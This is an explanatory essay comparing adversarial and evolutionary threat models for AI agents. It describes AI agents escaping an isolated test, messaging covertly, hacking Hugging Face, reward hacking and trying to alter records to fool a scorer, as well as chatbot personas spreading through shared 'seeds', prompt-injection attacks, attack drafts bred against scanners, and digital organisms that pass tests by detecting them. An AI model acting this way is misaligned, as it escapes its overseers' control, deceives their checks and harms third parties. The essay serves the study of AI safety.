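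A system can perform well on average and still do very badly in the worst case, even if it was built to face opponents. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an experiment with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Researchers trained a second program specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The second program won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. The researchers had expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, because the whole purpose of a Go program is to win.

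In an 1883 article on military ciphers, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works. The second of the article's six rules, as listed in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that a cipher system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. All the security should lie in the key, a short piece of information that the users can easily change. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the same idea as "the enemy knows the system".

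An army can't easily replace every cipher machine after the enemy captures one, but it can issue new keys. Petitcolas draws the general lesson that every secret is a place where a system can break, so designers should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should treat the design as public when they judge whether it is safe, though they don't have to publish it. Researchers study white-box attacks on AI for much the same reason. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but value them as tests against the worst case.

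### Outsiders, misusers and the AI system itself

An outsider who attacks an AI system is the adversary most familiar from ordinary computer security. He might send a forged invoice containing text meant to redirect a payment. The business owner and the company are both defending against him, so a defence can involve the owner, for instance by having her confirm the payment.

When somebody uses an AI system to attack others, the user is the adversary. A customer might ask an agent on the site to write convincing forged invoices to send to strangers. Asking him to confirm the request would be useless. Vassilev and colleagues treat getting around an owner's restrictions for such purposes as a separate attacker goal, especially relevant to systems that generate text and images. The people at risk may never have dealt with the company, so it has to protect them by restricting its own paying customers.

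The adversary may also be an AI system that pursues aims against its operators. The owner has already connected the invoice agent to a mailbox and a bank account, so it doesn't have to break into either. Operators also often rely on other AI systems to supervise a system like this. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* examines plans in which developers train or check a main system using helper systems, and rates the danger by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helpers. The incentive is high when training rewards the main system for scoring well with a helper, and lower when a helper only inspects the finished system.

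According to the same analysis, the "adversary" might in practice be the training procedure. If training reinforces whatever scores well, it will also reinforce outputs that the helper mistakenly scores well, even if the system doesn't want to deceive anyone. Either way, the helper has to withstand a search for its errors.

### Why assume hostility without evidence of it

Researchers who plan for a hostile AI system usually argue that tests of good behaviour can't rule out hostility, without claiming that any particular system is hostile. A system that shares its operators' aims will pass, but so will a system with other aims if it recognises the test and expects to gain by passing. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes this point even about a single final check before release, but adds that such deception would probably be hard, because the system would have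 only partial knowledge of the tests and no chance to practise on them.

The researchers therefore ask what the system could do if it were hostile. The answer depends on its abilities and access, which operators can usually measure and restrict more easily than its motives. If the bank lets the invoice agent pay out at most £500 a day, the agent can't steal more than that, whatever it is trying to do. Like Kerckhoffs's assumption that the enemy has the design, the assumption of hostility sets the standard that the defence has to meet. Making it doesn't require believing that the system is hostile.

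One weakness of this argument is that a hostile system might also perform badly on purpose when operators measure its abilities. Limits on access are safer to rely on, because the bank enforces the £500 cap however capable the agent is. But a payment cap doesn't prevent other harms, such as passing on private emails, so operators still have to work out everything the agent's access allows.

### The non-adversarial principle

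Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on giving advanced AI safe aims, objects to making such limits the main plan. He wrote in *Niceness is the first line of defense* (2017) that the first line of defence is to build an AI that does not want to hurt anyone. He argued that designers should at first think as though restrictions such as cutting off the Internet didn't exist, so that they aren't distracted from the AI's aims.

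The broader rule in *Non-Adversarial Principle* is that designers should ensure that an advanced AI and its operators never come into conflict, and should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them. Suppose they disconnect an AI from the Internet while it is still looking for a way to get online. They are then relying on that search to fail. To be confident that it will, they would have to rule out every route the AI might consider, including routes no human has thought of, which they can't list in advance. Even if the search fails, they have used computing power on an attempt to defeat them.

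The principle still allows for barriers. Engineers put a concrete containment shell around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts down, but they still design the reactor to avoid a meltdown. Similarly, designers should probably keep an AI off the Internet during development, while aiming for one that would be safe if somebody connected it by mistake. Yudkowsky, in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, applies the principle to each safety measure. Before deciding how to guard an off-switch, designers should ask how to build an agent that doesn't mind when someone presses it.

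Nobody has a general method for doing this, and *Non-Adversarial Principle* calls it a major open problem. It is hard because a search for ways to achieve an ordinary goal tends to include searches the designers don't want. A sufficiently capable agent that looks for any means of fetching coffee will also find reasons to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. If the designers block one way of avoiding shutdown, the same reasoning will lead the agent to another.

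Both approaches include barriers, so in practice they differ mostly in their priorities and in how they respond to a caught attempt. If the invoice agent tries to exceed its payment limit and the bank refuses, a company that had assumed hostility could say that its defence worked. Under the non-adversarial principle, the attempt shows that the design has failed, and the company should find out which assumption was wrong. This is sound advice even for people who doubt that anyone can fully satisfy the principle, because a company that only tightens the limit leaves the agent looking for a way past it. But until designers can verify an AI's aims, they can't know whether they have satisfied the principle, so they still need barriers strong enough to stop a hostile system.

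### Defences, and what each assumes about the adversary

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access that its task requires. An adversary can do harm only through the access he obtains, so this limits the harm without designers having to predict how he will obtain it. Vassilev and colleagues report that current protections against instructions hidden in documents are incomplete, so designers may prefer to assume that some attacks will succeed. They can split the work between models with different permissions. On the invoice site, one model could read invoices but have no ability to pay them. It would pass only a supplier's name and an amount to a second model, which pays only known accounts. A forged invoice could still cause a wrong payment to a known supplier, but it couldn't send money to the forger.

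Layered barriers rely on the adversary having limited resources, since he must spend effort on each one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways to steal the techniques behind advanced AI and stressed that no single measure protects against all of them. Radanliev, Santos and Maple reviewed 78 studies in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026) and similarly concluded that no single defence covers what an AI agent perceives, how it decides and what it does. Their analysis of agents relies partly on reasoning about how such systems work, and less on direct measurement.

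The protection also depends on whether the thief keeps his progress after a failure. Suppose there are three barriers that each stop nine attempts in ten, independently of one another. If he has to start again after every failure, he will need about a thousand attempts on average. If he can get past the scanner first and only then work on the payment limit, he will need about ten attempts for each barrier, or thirty in all.

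If the barriers share a weakness, an attack that gets past one may get past them all. The program that beat KataGo also exploited two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which it had not been trained to beat. Two scanners built on similar AI models could also share a weakness. A scanner and a bank's payment limit are less likely to fail together because they work in different ways.

Some defences depend on keeping information from the adversary. A password suits Kerckhoffs's principle because its owner can change it within minutes of a theft. AI developers' secrets are often much harder to replace. A company can't make a training technique secret again once a rival has learned it, and an employee can give away the main idea in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all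 of it. Doing this well enough to stop states is expensive. It could involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting of staff and restrictions on researchers' travel, and would probably change how the organisation works.

Red-teaming, in which defenders or people they hire play the attacker, depends on being able to imitate how a real adversary searches for weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, but note that this is difficult and slow, so evaluations of new defences are often less rigorous than they should be. The researchers also have an interest in their defence surviving. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but an attack may fail only because the red team had less time or imagination than a real attacker would have.

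Attribution means finding out who carried out an attack, and deterrence means discouraging attacks by threatening consequences. Attribution requires an adversary whom investigators can identify and find again. Deterrence also requires the adversary to foresee the consequences and care about them. If a thief expects to gain £10,000 and thinks he has a 5% chance of being identified, the expected penalty outweighs the gain only if he considers the penalty worse than losing £200,000. At a 50% chance, that threshold falls to £20,000, so better attribution makes moderate penalties effective.

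State-sponsored attackers are harder to deter because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, they may have legal cover. An AI system could be deterred only if it had aims that its operators could frustrate and expected them to do so. Least privilege works without deterrence, because the bank's limit blocks the payment even if the agent does not care about being caught.

### Whether researchers assume too strong an attacker

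Protecting a model against a strong attacker is expensive and usually reduces its performance, so it can do more harm than good where attacks are rare. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), advise most companies against building robust models, which an attacker can't easily fool. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

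They work out when the loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models do equally well when

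z = A × p

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model must therefore be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even if it costs no more to train.

Raff and colleagues recognise that the answer changes when attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. A bank that wrongly approves a loan to an honest customer can often recover the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, then under the same model the company can give up about 8.7 points of accuracy for a robust model that is 86.3% accurate.

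The formula also treats p as fixed, which may not hold against an adaptive adversary. If every attack succeeds, more people will probably try, and if attacks reached 10% of inputs, giving up 9.5 points would be justified even with equal costs. A company should therefore use the rate it expects once attackers know the attack works. For an internal model that no outsider can reach or profit from fooling, that rate may still be close to zero, in which case the advice of Raff and colleagues holds.

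In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues object to how much access researchers give their imagined attackers. Research on fooling AI models often lets the attacker query a model directly and without limit, and ignores any defence outside the model. In one published attack, a hospital employee wants to hide an improper look at a patient's records from software that flags unusual access. The attack assumed that the employee fully understood the detection model and knew all or part of the hospital's access records. Even 30% of a week's records comes to nearly 25,000 requests, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of only about 140. Eykholt and colleagues argue that the employee would need help from the hospital's technical staff to get that much access, and that those staff could bypass the detector altogether.

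The case for assuming a strong adversary is that weaker assumptions have failed repeatedly. Defences tested only on fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. Eykholt and colleagues themselves recount that Athalye and others broke many published defences with adaptive attacks, which is why reviewers became so demanding. Lowe's attack on Needham's protocol is an older case of a weak assumption failing.

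Separating knowledge from access can settle much of this dispute. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender assumes that the enemy knows the design but not the key, and need not assume that he has unlimited use of the machine. The invoice company can assume that the thief knows exactly how its scanner works and still limit how often he can test drafts against it. Eykholt and colleagues found that attackers' preliminary probing is often conspicuous, and that simple detection could stop some existing attacks before they began, though perhaps not in every application. The company then has to assume that the thief knows how these outer defences work too. If he knows about the limit of ten submissions per account, he will open more accounts, so the limit is only as good as the company's checks on who opens them.

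## How the two threat models differ, and cases that are hard to classify

Engineers who expect accidents judge a defence by its average loss, and those who expect a thief judge it by the worst loss he could cause. Selection needs a third calculation, because the mixture of agents changes while the defence is in place. Standard formulas show the difference. Let L(d, i) be the loss from one agent of variant i when the company uses defence d, and let p(i) be that variant's share of the agents in use. The defence then has to limit

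- under chance, the sum Σ p(i) L(d, i), with fixed shares p(i);
- under selection, the same sum, with shares that follow the replicator update from one round of copying to the next, given the variants' fitness under d;
- against an adversary, max L(d, i), the largest loss from any variant he can use.

Suppose the invoice site has 1,000 agents of three kinds, and a round of copying takes a month. The figures are invented.

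| Agent | Share | Loss per month | Copies left per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | £1 | 1.0 |
| Quick | 9% | £10 | 1.5 |
| Reckless | 1% | £100 | 0.8 |

Under chance, the average loss is 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100, or £2.80 a month. An adversary who can get a victim to use the agent of his choice raises that victim's loss to £100. Under selection, the average starts at £2.80 and reaches about £8.70 after ten rounds, when 85% of the agents are quick. It approaches £10 as quick agents take over. Reckless agents almost disappear, because owners who lose £100 tend to delete them before they leave many copies. If nothing limits the site's growth, there are about 6,100 agents after ten rounds, and their owners together lose about £53,000 a month, up from £2,800.

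The choice of formula can decide what the company should fix first. Suppose it can afford either to block the reckless agents' bad payments or to check the quick agents' invoices, but not both. Each measure removes all losses from the agents it targets, and neither affects copying. Under chance, the two are almost equally good, since blocking lowers the average loss to £1.80 and checking lowers it to £1.90. Against an adversary, only blocking helps, cutting the worst loss from £100 to £10. Under selection, blocking barely changes the average loss after ten rounds, while checking reduces it to about 17p.

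A defence can also change fitness. If a scanner deleted half of all quick agents each month, they would leave an average of 0.75 copies each, and the average loss would move towards £1. This assumes that no quick agent evades the scanner.

The adversary's formula gives an upper limit, because a real thief is after his own gain and may not care how much his victims lose. He gains nothing when reckless agents waste money on duplicate orders from honest suppliers, so he would rather his victims used quick agents, which pay his forged invoices. Selection and an adversary favour the same variant only when the one that leaves the most copies also serves the adversary's goal. If reckless agents left two copies a month, selection alone would raise the average loss to about £66 after ten rounds, and eventually towards £100. Selection can also make the site safer. If quick agents left only 0.8 copies,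 the average loss would fall towards £1 without any defence.

### What an opponent can do that selection cannot

A thief can accept losses now for a later gain. He might publish an excellent, honest agent for six months, wait until thousands of businesses rely on it, and then add the theft in an update. Selection cannot favour the honest version for what a later version will steal, because each version spreads or disappears according to what it does now. But selection can favour a variant without anyone understanding why it works. In the token market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, silent prompts took over although the model writing them had no information that silence was an advantage. The difference in foresight is smaller when a language model writes the variants, because it can direct its changes towards a goal.

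Selection causes large-scale harm only if agents are copied. If nobody copies a reckless agent, the harm it does is just an accident, however expensive. A thief doesn't depend on copying and may need only one success against one rich victim. A site that banned copying would therefore have little to fear from selection but would still have to deal with thieves.

Opponents can also coordinate. Ten thieves can share out the work and agree to steal small amounts so that the company doesn't investigate. Quick agents can't hold back for the good of quick agents in general. Even if slowing down slightly would save them all from a crackdown, faster versions will outcopy slower ones until the crackdown comes. Cooperation has evolved many times in nature, but it usually spreads where the benefit goes mainly to relatives of those that make the sacrifice.

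A threat can affect the thief before the company carries it out, but it doesn't change the share of quick agents until the company deletes some of them. The customers who copy the agents are people, though, and can respond to a warning label or a fee. If they then copy fewer quick agents, the threat has lowered those agents' fitness.

A thief may stop when he has enough money or when the risk outweighs the gain. Selection among the three kinds of agent slows down as the quick ones approach 100% of the population, and starts again when somebody writes a quicker one. The owners' past losses don't affect selection unless they change which agents the owners copy.

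### Four ways for a measure to fail

The company's ranking program has to rank agents by something it can measure. Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 observation by the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. Suppose the company ranks agents by invoices paid per hour, because in its early records the faster agents were also the better ones.

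- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high measurement also selects for error in the measurement. If true quality varies as much as the error does, and both follow a bell curve, an agent that scores ten points above average is only about five points better than average.
- **Extremal.** The relationship between the measure and the goal changes at extreme values. Among ordinary agents, the slow ones may be slow because somebody wrote them badly, but the very fastest are fast because they check nothing.
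- **Causal.** The company's own action breaks the relationship. If it moves all the agents to faster servers, speeds will rise and quality won't.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody with a different goal exploits the measure, as the thief would by making his agent fast in order to reach the top of the list.

Regressional and extremal failures need only selection pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection as one form of it, so these failures can occur in a population where nobody is trying to cheat. Adversarial failures require another agent with its own goal. Causal failures come from the company itself, so they belong to neither threat model, although an adversary can deliberately bring about regressional, extremal or causal failures.

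In one of their models, an adversary can exploit selection done by someone else. The company ranks agents by G + X, where G is true quality and X is measurement error. The thief learns the formula, then publishes the draft agents with the highest product of X and his own gain. Across all possible drafts, this product is a poor guide to his gain, because it is also high when both factors are negative, as with drafts that the ranking underrates and that would lose him money. But the company then promotes the agents with the highest scores, which tend to have a large positive X. Among those, a high product means a high gain for the thief, so the company's selection removes most of the drafts that would lose him money.

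*Embedded Agency* (2019) considers regressional failures the easiest of these failures to deal with, since a statistician can estimate the error and correct for it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the observed range. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that even without an opponent, optimising a measure too hard may be useless or actively harmful, depending on the distribution of gaps between the measure and the goal. Harm is more likely when this distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps occur more often.

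An adversarial threat from AI systems themselves seemed remote only a few years ago. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against an imperfect scorer, says its results probably don't include adversarial effects, because the models were too weak to manipulate the scorer. It also says the patterns it found might not hold for models that could.

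### An attacker who breeds his attacks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists selection pressures and security threats as separate sources of risk in groups of AI agents, and gives each its own research agenda. It suggests addressing selection by designing environments and simulating the pressures in advance, and security threats through secure protocols, threat detection and adversarial testing. It says its categories may overlap, and several cases do involve both selection and an opponent. For each case, it helps to ask what was copied, what was selected and what was planned.

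Suppose the thief uses a program to write drafts of the stealing agent instead of writing them by hand. The program makes a hundred variants, runs them through his own copy of the company's scanner, keeps the five with the lowest suspicion scores, has a language model rewrite them, and repeats. The program copies and selects drafts, but the thief has planned the goal, the selection criterion and what he will do with the winner.

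This is real evolution, in a breeder scenario where the breeder is the adversary. The company should still use the adversary's formula, because it will face the best draft the program finds. The thief also has an adversary's weaknesses, since he can be deterred and the breeding stops when he stops.

How much an attacker gains from breeding drafts depends on the scanner's output. Suppose a draft must get six separate phrases right, and a random rewrite has a one in ten chance of getting each one right. If the scanner returns only pass or fail, he will need about a million random drafts. If it returns a score that improves with each correct phrase, he can fix the phrases one at a time in about sixty drafts. The successful draft may also work for reasons he doesn't understand, so a company that considers only the tricks a person would think of could miss it.

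### A planted variant that spreads without its author

The thief could also plant one harmful change in a population of self-modifying agents and then leave. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that update their own weights, memory, tools or structure without a person approving each step. In an ordinary agent, a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice lasts until the session ends. A self-modifying agent may save the instruction to memory, train on it or build it into a new tool. The instruction can then outlast the attacker's access, and the agent it targeted also helps spread the attack.

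Lin and colleagues tested 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework designed around self-modification. They report that all 40 persisted, but also that the framework's security scanner blocked one. This is good evidence that a planted change can last, but weaker evidence of selection, since a line may stay in memory simply because nothing deletes it. They cite earlier work as evidence of spread from one agent to another. They also describe a ratchet in which a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the agent's library permanently. This would be selection if agents with the tool were copied more often.

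Here the instruction or the tool is copied. The attacker plans the first copy, and after that its spread depends on its fitness. If he plants it in a reckless agent that leaves 0.8 copies a month on average, the expected number of copies after ten months is about 0.1. If he plants it in a quick agent that leaves 1.5 a month, on a site with 999 others that each leave one, his variant makes up more than half the population after eighteen months. An attacker who wants a lasting effect therefore has reason to make his agent popular, and the variant that serves his goal is then also the one selection favours.

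Once the attacker has planted the theft, he can't control what happens to it. A customer may edit the agent and accidentally remove the theft but keep the speed. If the theft sometimes gets agents deleted, the fast version without it will be copied more than his. Or the theft may survive long after he has been arrested, with agents still sending money to an account he can't use. The adversary's formula is right for choosing defences against the planting, but the company needs the selection formula to estimate losses afterwards.

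### Personas that users repost

A persona is the character that a chatbot plays in conversation. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes personas that persuaded users to promote them online. She looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, if not more, recorded 115 cases, and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Users and their chatbots often shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also made "spores", which are records that restore one particular persona, sometimes in another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, and about half worked.

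The things copied were pieces of text. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to these cases, treats the text pattern as the thing that reproduces and the persona as a symptom of it. On this view, a persona's apparent aims are a poor guide to the danger. A chatbot may express a sincere wish for friendship while the pattern that produced the persona spreads by taking up more and more of the user's life.

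Selection among these texts is plausible, since a prompt that asks people to repost it will probably get more reposts, as with chain letters. But Lopez reports that the personas' main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases. If so, the personas are similar because they came from the same model, and not necessarily through common descent. Most cases began with ChatGPT 4o. The number of cases rose sharply in April 2025, shortly after an update to that model, and tailed off in August after OpenAI retired it. Changes to the model could explain this rise and fall even if no seed spread better than another.

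To demonstrate selection, researchers would have to follow rival seeds and measure which wordings people copied most. *Persona Parasitology* predicts distinct strains suited to different platforms and kinds of user, and says that if the personas still look uniform in late 2026, this will count against strong selection.

There was certainly some planning, since users and their chatbots wrote seeds to produce more personas, tested them, and posted them. One commenter objected that such users may believe they are helping a fellow sentient being, which would make them misguided altruists rather than hosts of a parasite. It is less clear whether the chatbots planned anything. Lopez takes seriously the possibility that they were agents with their own aims, but thinks it most likely that they mostly stumbled into a self-perpetuating pattern.

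Countermeasures might help settle the matter. *Persona Parasitology* predicts that if AI companies start filtering out this material, versions that get past the filters will appear within months. An intelligent opponent would also try to evade the filters, so the essay recommends checking whether the new versions look like the product of careful reasoning or of many variants, most of which failed. Even signs of careful reasoning wouldn't show whether the chatbots or their users had done it.

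### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, without Internet access. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software, got onto the Internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a member of Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

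OpenAI itself launched the agents. They copied information, tools, login details and sometimes goals from one another. Some messages may have spread because they were better at getting agents to repeat them. METR notes that agents had set up another board about five hours before the main one and used it far less, but nobody can tell from one pair of boards whether the difference was luck.

The evidence of planning is much stronger. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent once asked the rest to wait while it prepared its next step, and they did.

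The agents also acted on a false belief, which helps to separate foresight from selection. Most of them had already obtained the answer to their own task by cheating. They thought the automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had not found in the intended way. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented this check. The agents nevertheless spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked, and they researched ways to alter their own records, though none of this gained them points. They were reacting to a penalty they expected. Selection during the test could not have produced this response, because a check that doesn't exist can't remove any variants.

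The adversarial model fits the events of July better. The agents planned around obstacles, divided up the work and tried to avoid detection. However, their goal was to pass a test, and the damage to Hugging Face was a by-product. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) interprets the incident as an extended case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers didn't intend. The agents' messages support this interpretation, since 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from the 22% that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an adversarial failure of the kind that models in 2022 were too weak to cause.

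The agents did not act as a unified opponent, since they got in each other's way and ignored some requests to stop. METR's report, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. The report also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

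Something closer to selection happened earlier, in training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training reinforced it. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the first such notes to May, and says that the agents that set up the July message board had been trained while an earlier one existed. The training resembled selection in that behaviour became more common because it had succeeded, without anyone at OpenAI wanting it, although training a single model is not selection among competing copies.

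This part of the explanation is less certain than the account of the attack, because METR's investigation did not cover training and OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed to what the agents did in July. OpenAI is addressing both possibilities by isolating its test environments more strictly and imposing stricter requirements on models' behaviour from training onwards.

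## Whether behaviour alone can be dangerous

The intrusion into Hugging Face would have done the same damage whether or not the agents felt anything, and whether they understood it as a crime or as a step in a test. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue more broadly that evolving AI could harm people long before it becomes as clever as humans, because harmful organisms are often not clever at all. Critics reply that today's AI systems don't want anything, so comparisons with organisms are misleading.

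### Sentience, intelligence, agency and intent

Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, including unfamiliar ones. A system has agency to the extent that it acts on the world to bring about some outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way. It has intent if it represents that outcome and acts because it expects the action to produce it. These working definitions are all open to dispute. The engineer Eric Drexler mentions in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that two researchers collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence alone.

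The four can occur separately. A mouse can presumably feel pain but can't make a complex plan. A thermostat has a trace of agency, since it turns on the heating when the room gets cold, but it has no concept of a warm room. A language model that answers a hard chemistry question and then does nothing until the next one shows intelligence with very little agency. Drexler calls this responsive agency, meaning the system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task. The invoice agent has more agency because it carries out a series of steps on its own.

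Sentience may not come with intelligence either. Stibel (2026), in *From chemistry to cognition*, argues that thinking and consciousness evolved in separate lineages and concludes that machines will not become conscious just by becoming more intelligent. *AI and the coming mental health zombie apocalypse* predicts AIs with more general intelligence than any human and less awareness of their own minds than a dog. Both claims are conjectures, since there is no agreed test for machine consciousness. The second essay also warns that people tend to assume that whatever seems conscious is conscious. This could make them nervous about a chatbot that talks about its feelings and careless about a payment script that seems to have none.

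### The argument and its premises

The argument that behaviour alone can be dangerous has three premises:

1. The harm a system causes depends on what it does, whatever it feels or means.
2. Selection can produce behaviour that is well suited to its environment without anyone foreseeing the result.
3. Such behaviour can include exploiting others and evading controls.

If all three are true, a system can be dangerous without sentience, high intelligence or intent. This shows only that such danger is possible. Most bacteria and most simple programs do people no harm.

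The first premise is almost trivially true of harm that has already happened. An owner loses the same amount on a forged invoice whether her agent paid it by mistake or out of malice. The premise is less reliable for predicting future harm, because a malicious agent will look for another way to steal when she blocks the first, while a careless one won't. The second premise is standard evolutionary biology, and it also fits the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues, where nobody told the agents what was rewarded. The third premise needs evidence the most.

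### Rabies and cyanobacteria

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives rabies as its example of manipulation without intelligence. A virus has no nervous system and can't copy itself without a host's cells. Rabies usually enters a mammal through a bite and travels to the brain. Some infected animals become restless and aggressive while the virus is in their saliva, so their bites pass it on.

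Hueffer, Khatri and colleagues (2017), in *Rabies virus modifies host behaviour through a snake-toxin like region*, studied how rabies changes its host's behaviour. A protein on the surface of the virus includes a short stretch that resembles a snake toxin. The team made this fragment by itself and found that it blocks receptors through which brain cells respond to acetylcholine, a chemical messenger. When they injected it into seven small worms, whose throats pump in response to acetylcholine, the pumping stopped completely in six. Mice that received the fragment in the fluid of the brain ran about more than mice that received the same building blocks in scrambled order. When the team changed one building block so that the fragment no longer blocked the receptor, the fragment had no effect on the mice.

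A fragment of a protein can therefore change how a mammal behaves, but this does not establish that selection favoured the protein because it changes behaviour. The mice became more active, which is one sign of rabies, but the experiment did not show that they bit more or that biting spread the virus better. Hueffer and colleagues caution that manipulation is often hard to distinguish from the general effects of being ill. A later review, *Exploiting hosts and vectors*, still finds little evidence that viruses alter behaviour as an adaptation for spreading. Rabies therefore supports the first premise better than the third. Whatever the reason infected animals bite, rabies causes about 60,000 casualties a year and kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms (Lian, Hueffer and Weltzin, 2022, *Interactions between the rabies virus and nicotinic acetylcholine receptors*).

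Cyanobacteria changed their environment on a much larger scale. These single-celled organisms use sunlight to make sugar from water and carbon dioxide, and they give off oxygen as waste. The atmosphere contained almost no free oxygen when they first spread, but over a very long time their waste added it. The oxygen made animals possible, but it was probably poisonous to many of the microbes then alive, and nobody knows how many kinds died out.

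Cyanobacteria caused this change as a by-product of their growth, without exploiting or evading anything, and it became so large because there were so many of them. Software can cause trouble in the same way. An agent that checks a bank's server once a second is no problem, but ten million copies of it could stop the server from working, and the bank couldn't detect that risk by examining one copy for bad intentions.

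### Parasites in Tierra

Evolution inside computers gives better evidence for exploitation, because researchers can read every instruction of the programs. The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer populated by programs that copy themselves. In the version described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), the programs shared a memory with room for 60,000 instructions and took turns on the processor. Copying occasionally introduced an error. When the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began to delete programs, generally the older ones and those that malfunctioned. Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself.

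Programs in Tierra find sections of code by searching for short patterns of ones and zeros. In the first program, 1100 marked the start of the copying routine and 1110 marked the end of the program. Ray (1995), in *parasites*, explains that if a copying error changes the third digit of 1100, the program finds an "end" halfway through itself, measures its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and copies only those 45, so its offspring has no copying routine.

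The short program can't reproduce by itself, but Tierra let programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it. When the short program searches for the pattern 1100 and doesn't find it in its own code, the search continues into neighbouring memory. If a complete program is close enough, the short one runs its neighbour's copying routine, which copies the short program. It is a parasite, and because it is shorter than its host, it takes less time to copy. Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and Ray's laptop could execute 12 million in an hour.

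Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites, and later a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could evade this resistance. Some programs became what Ray calls hyper-parasites. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite spent its processor time copying the hyper-parasite.

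This strongly supports the second and third premises, at least inside a computer. Ray wrote the first program without any ability to exploit others, and none of its descendants could represent a plan. But he designed Tierra so that programs could survive many random changes, and he let them run each other's code. The parasites exploited this access, which a different designer might have blocked. They harmed their hosts only by competing with them for space and time.

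### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and robots, includes a closer parallel to a safety test. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. His organisms could gain processing speed by performing certain tasks, and so copy themselves faster. He wanted to prevent such improvements so that he could study other effects of mutation.

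He therefore had the system pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. The system deleted mutants that were faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population. The average rate of copying stayed level for a while, as he had intended, but then began to rise.

Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time. Some had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test, returned to the population, and copied themselves faster than their parents had.

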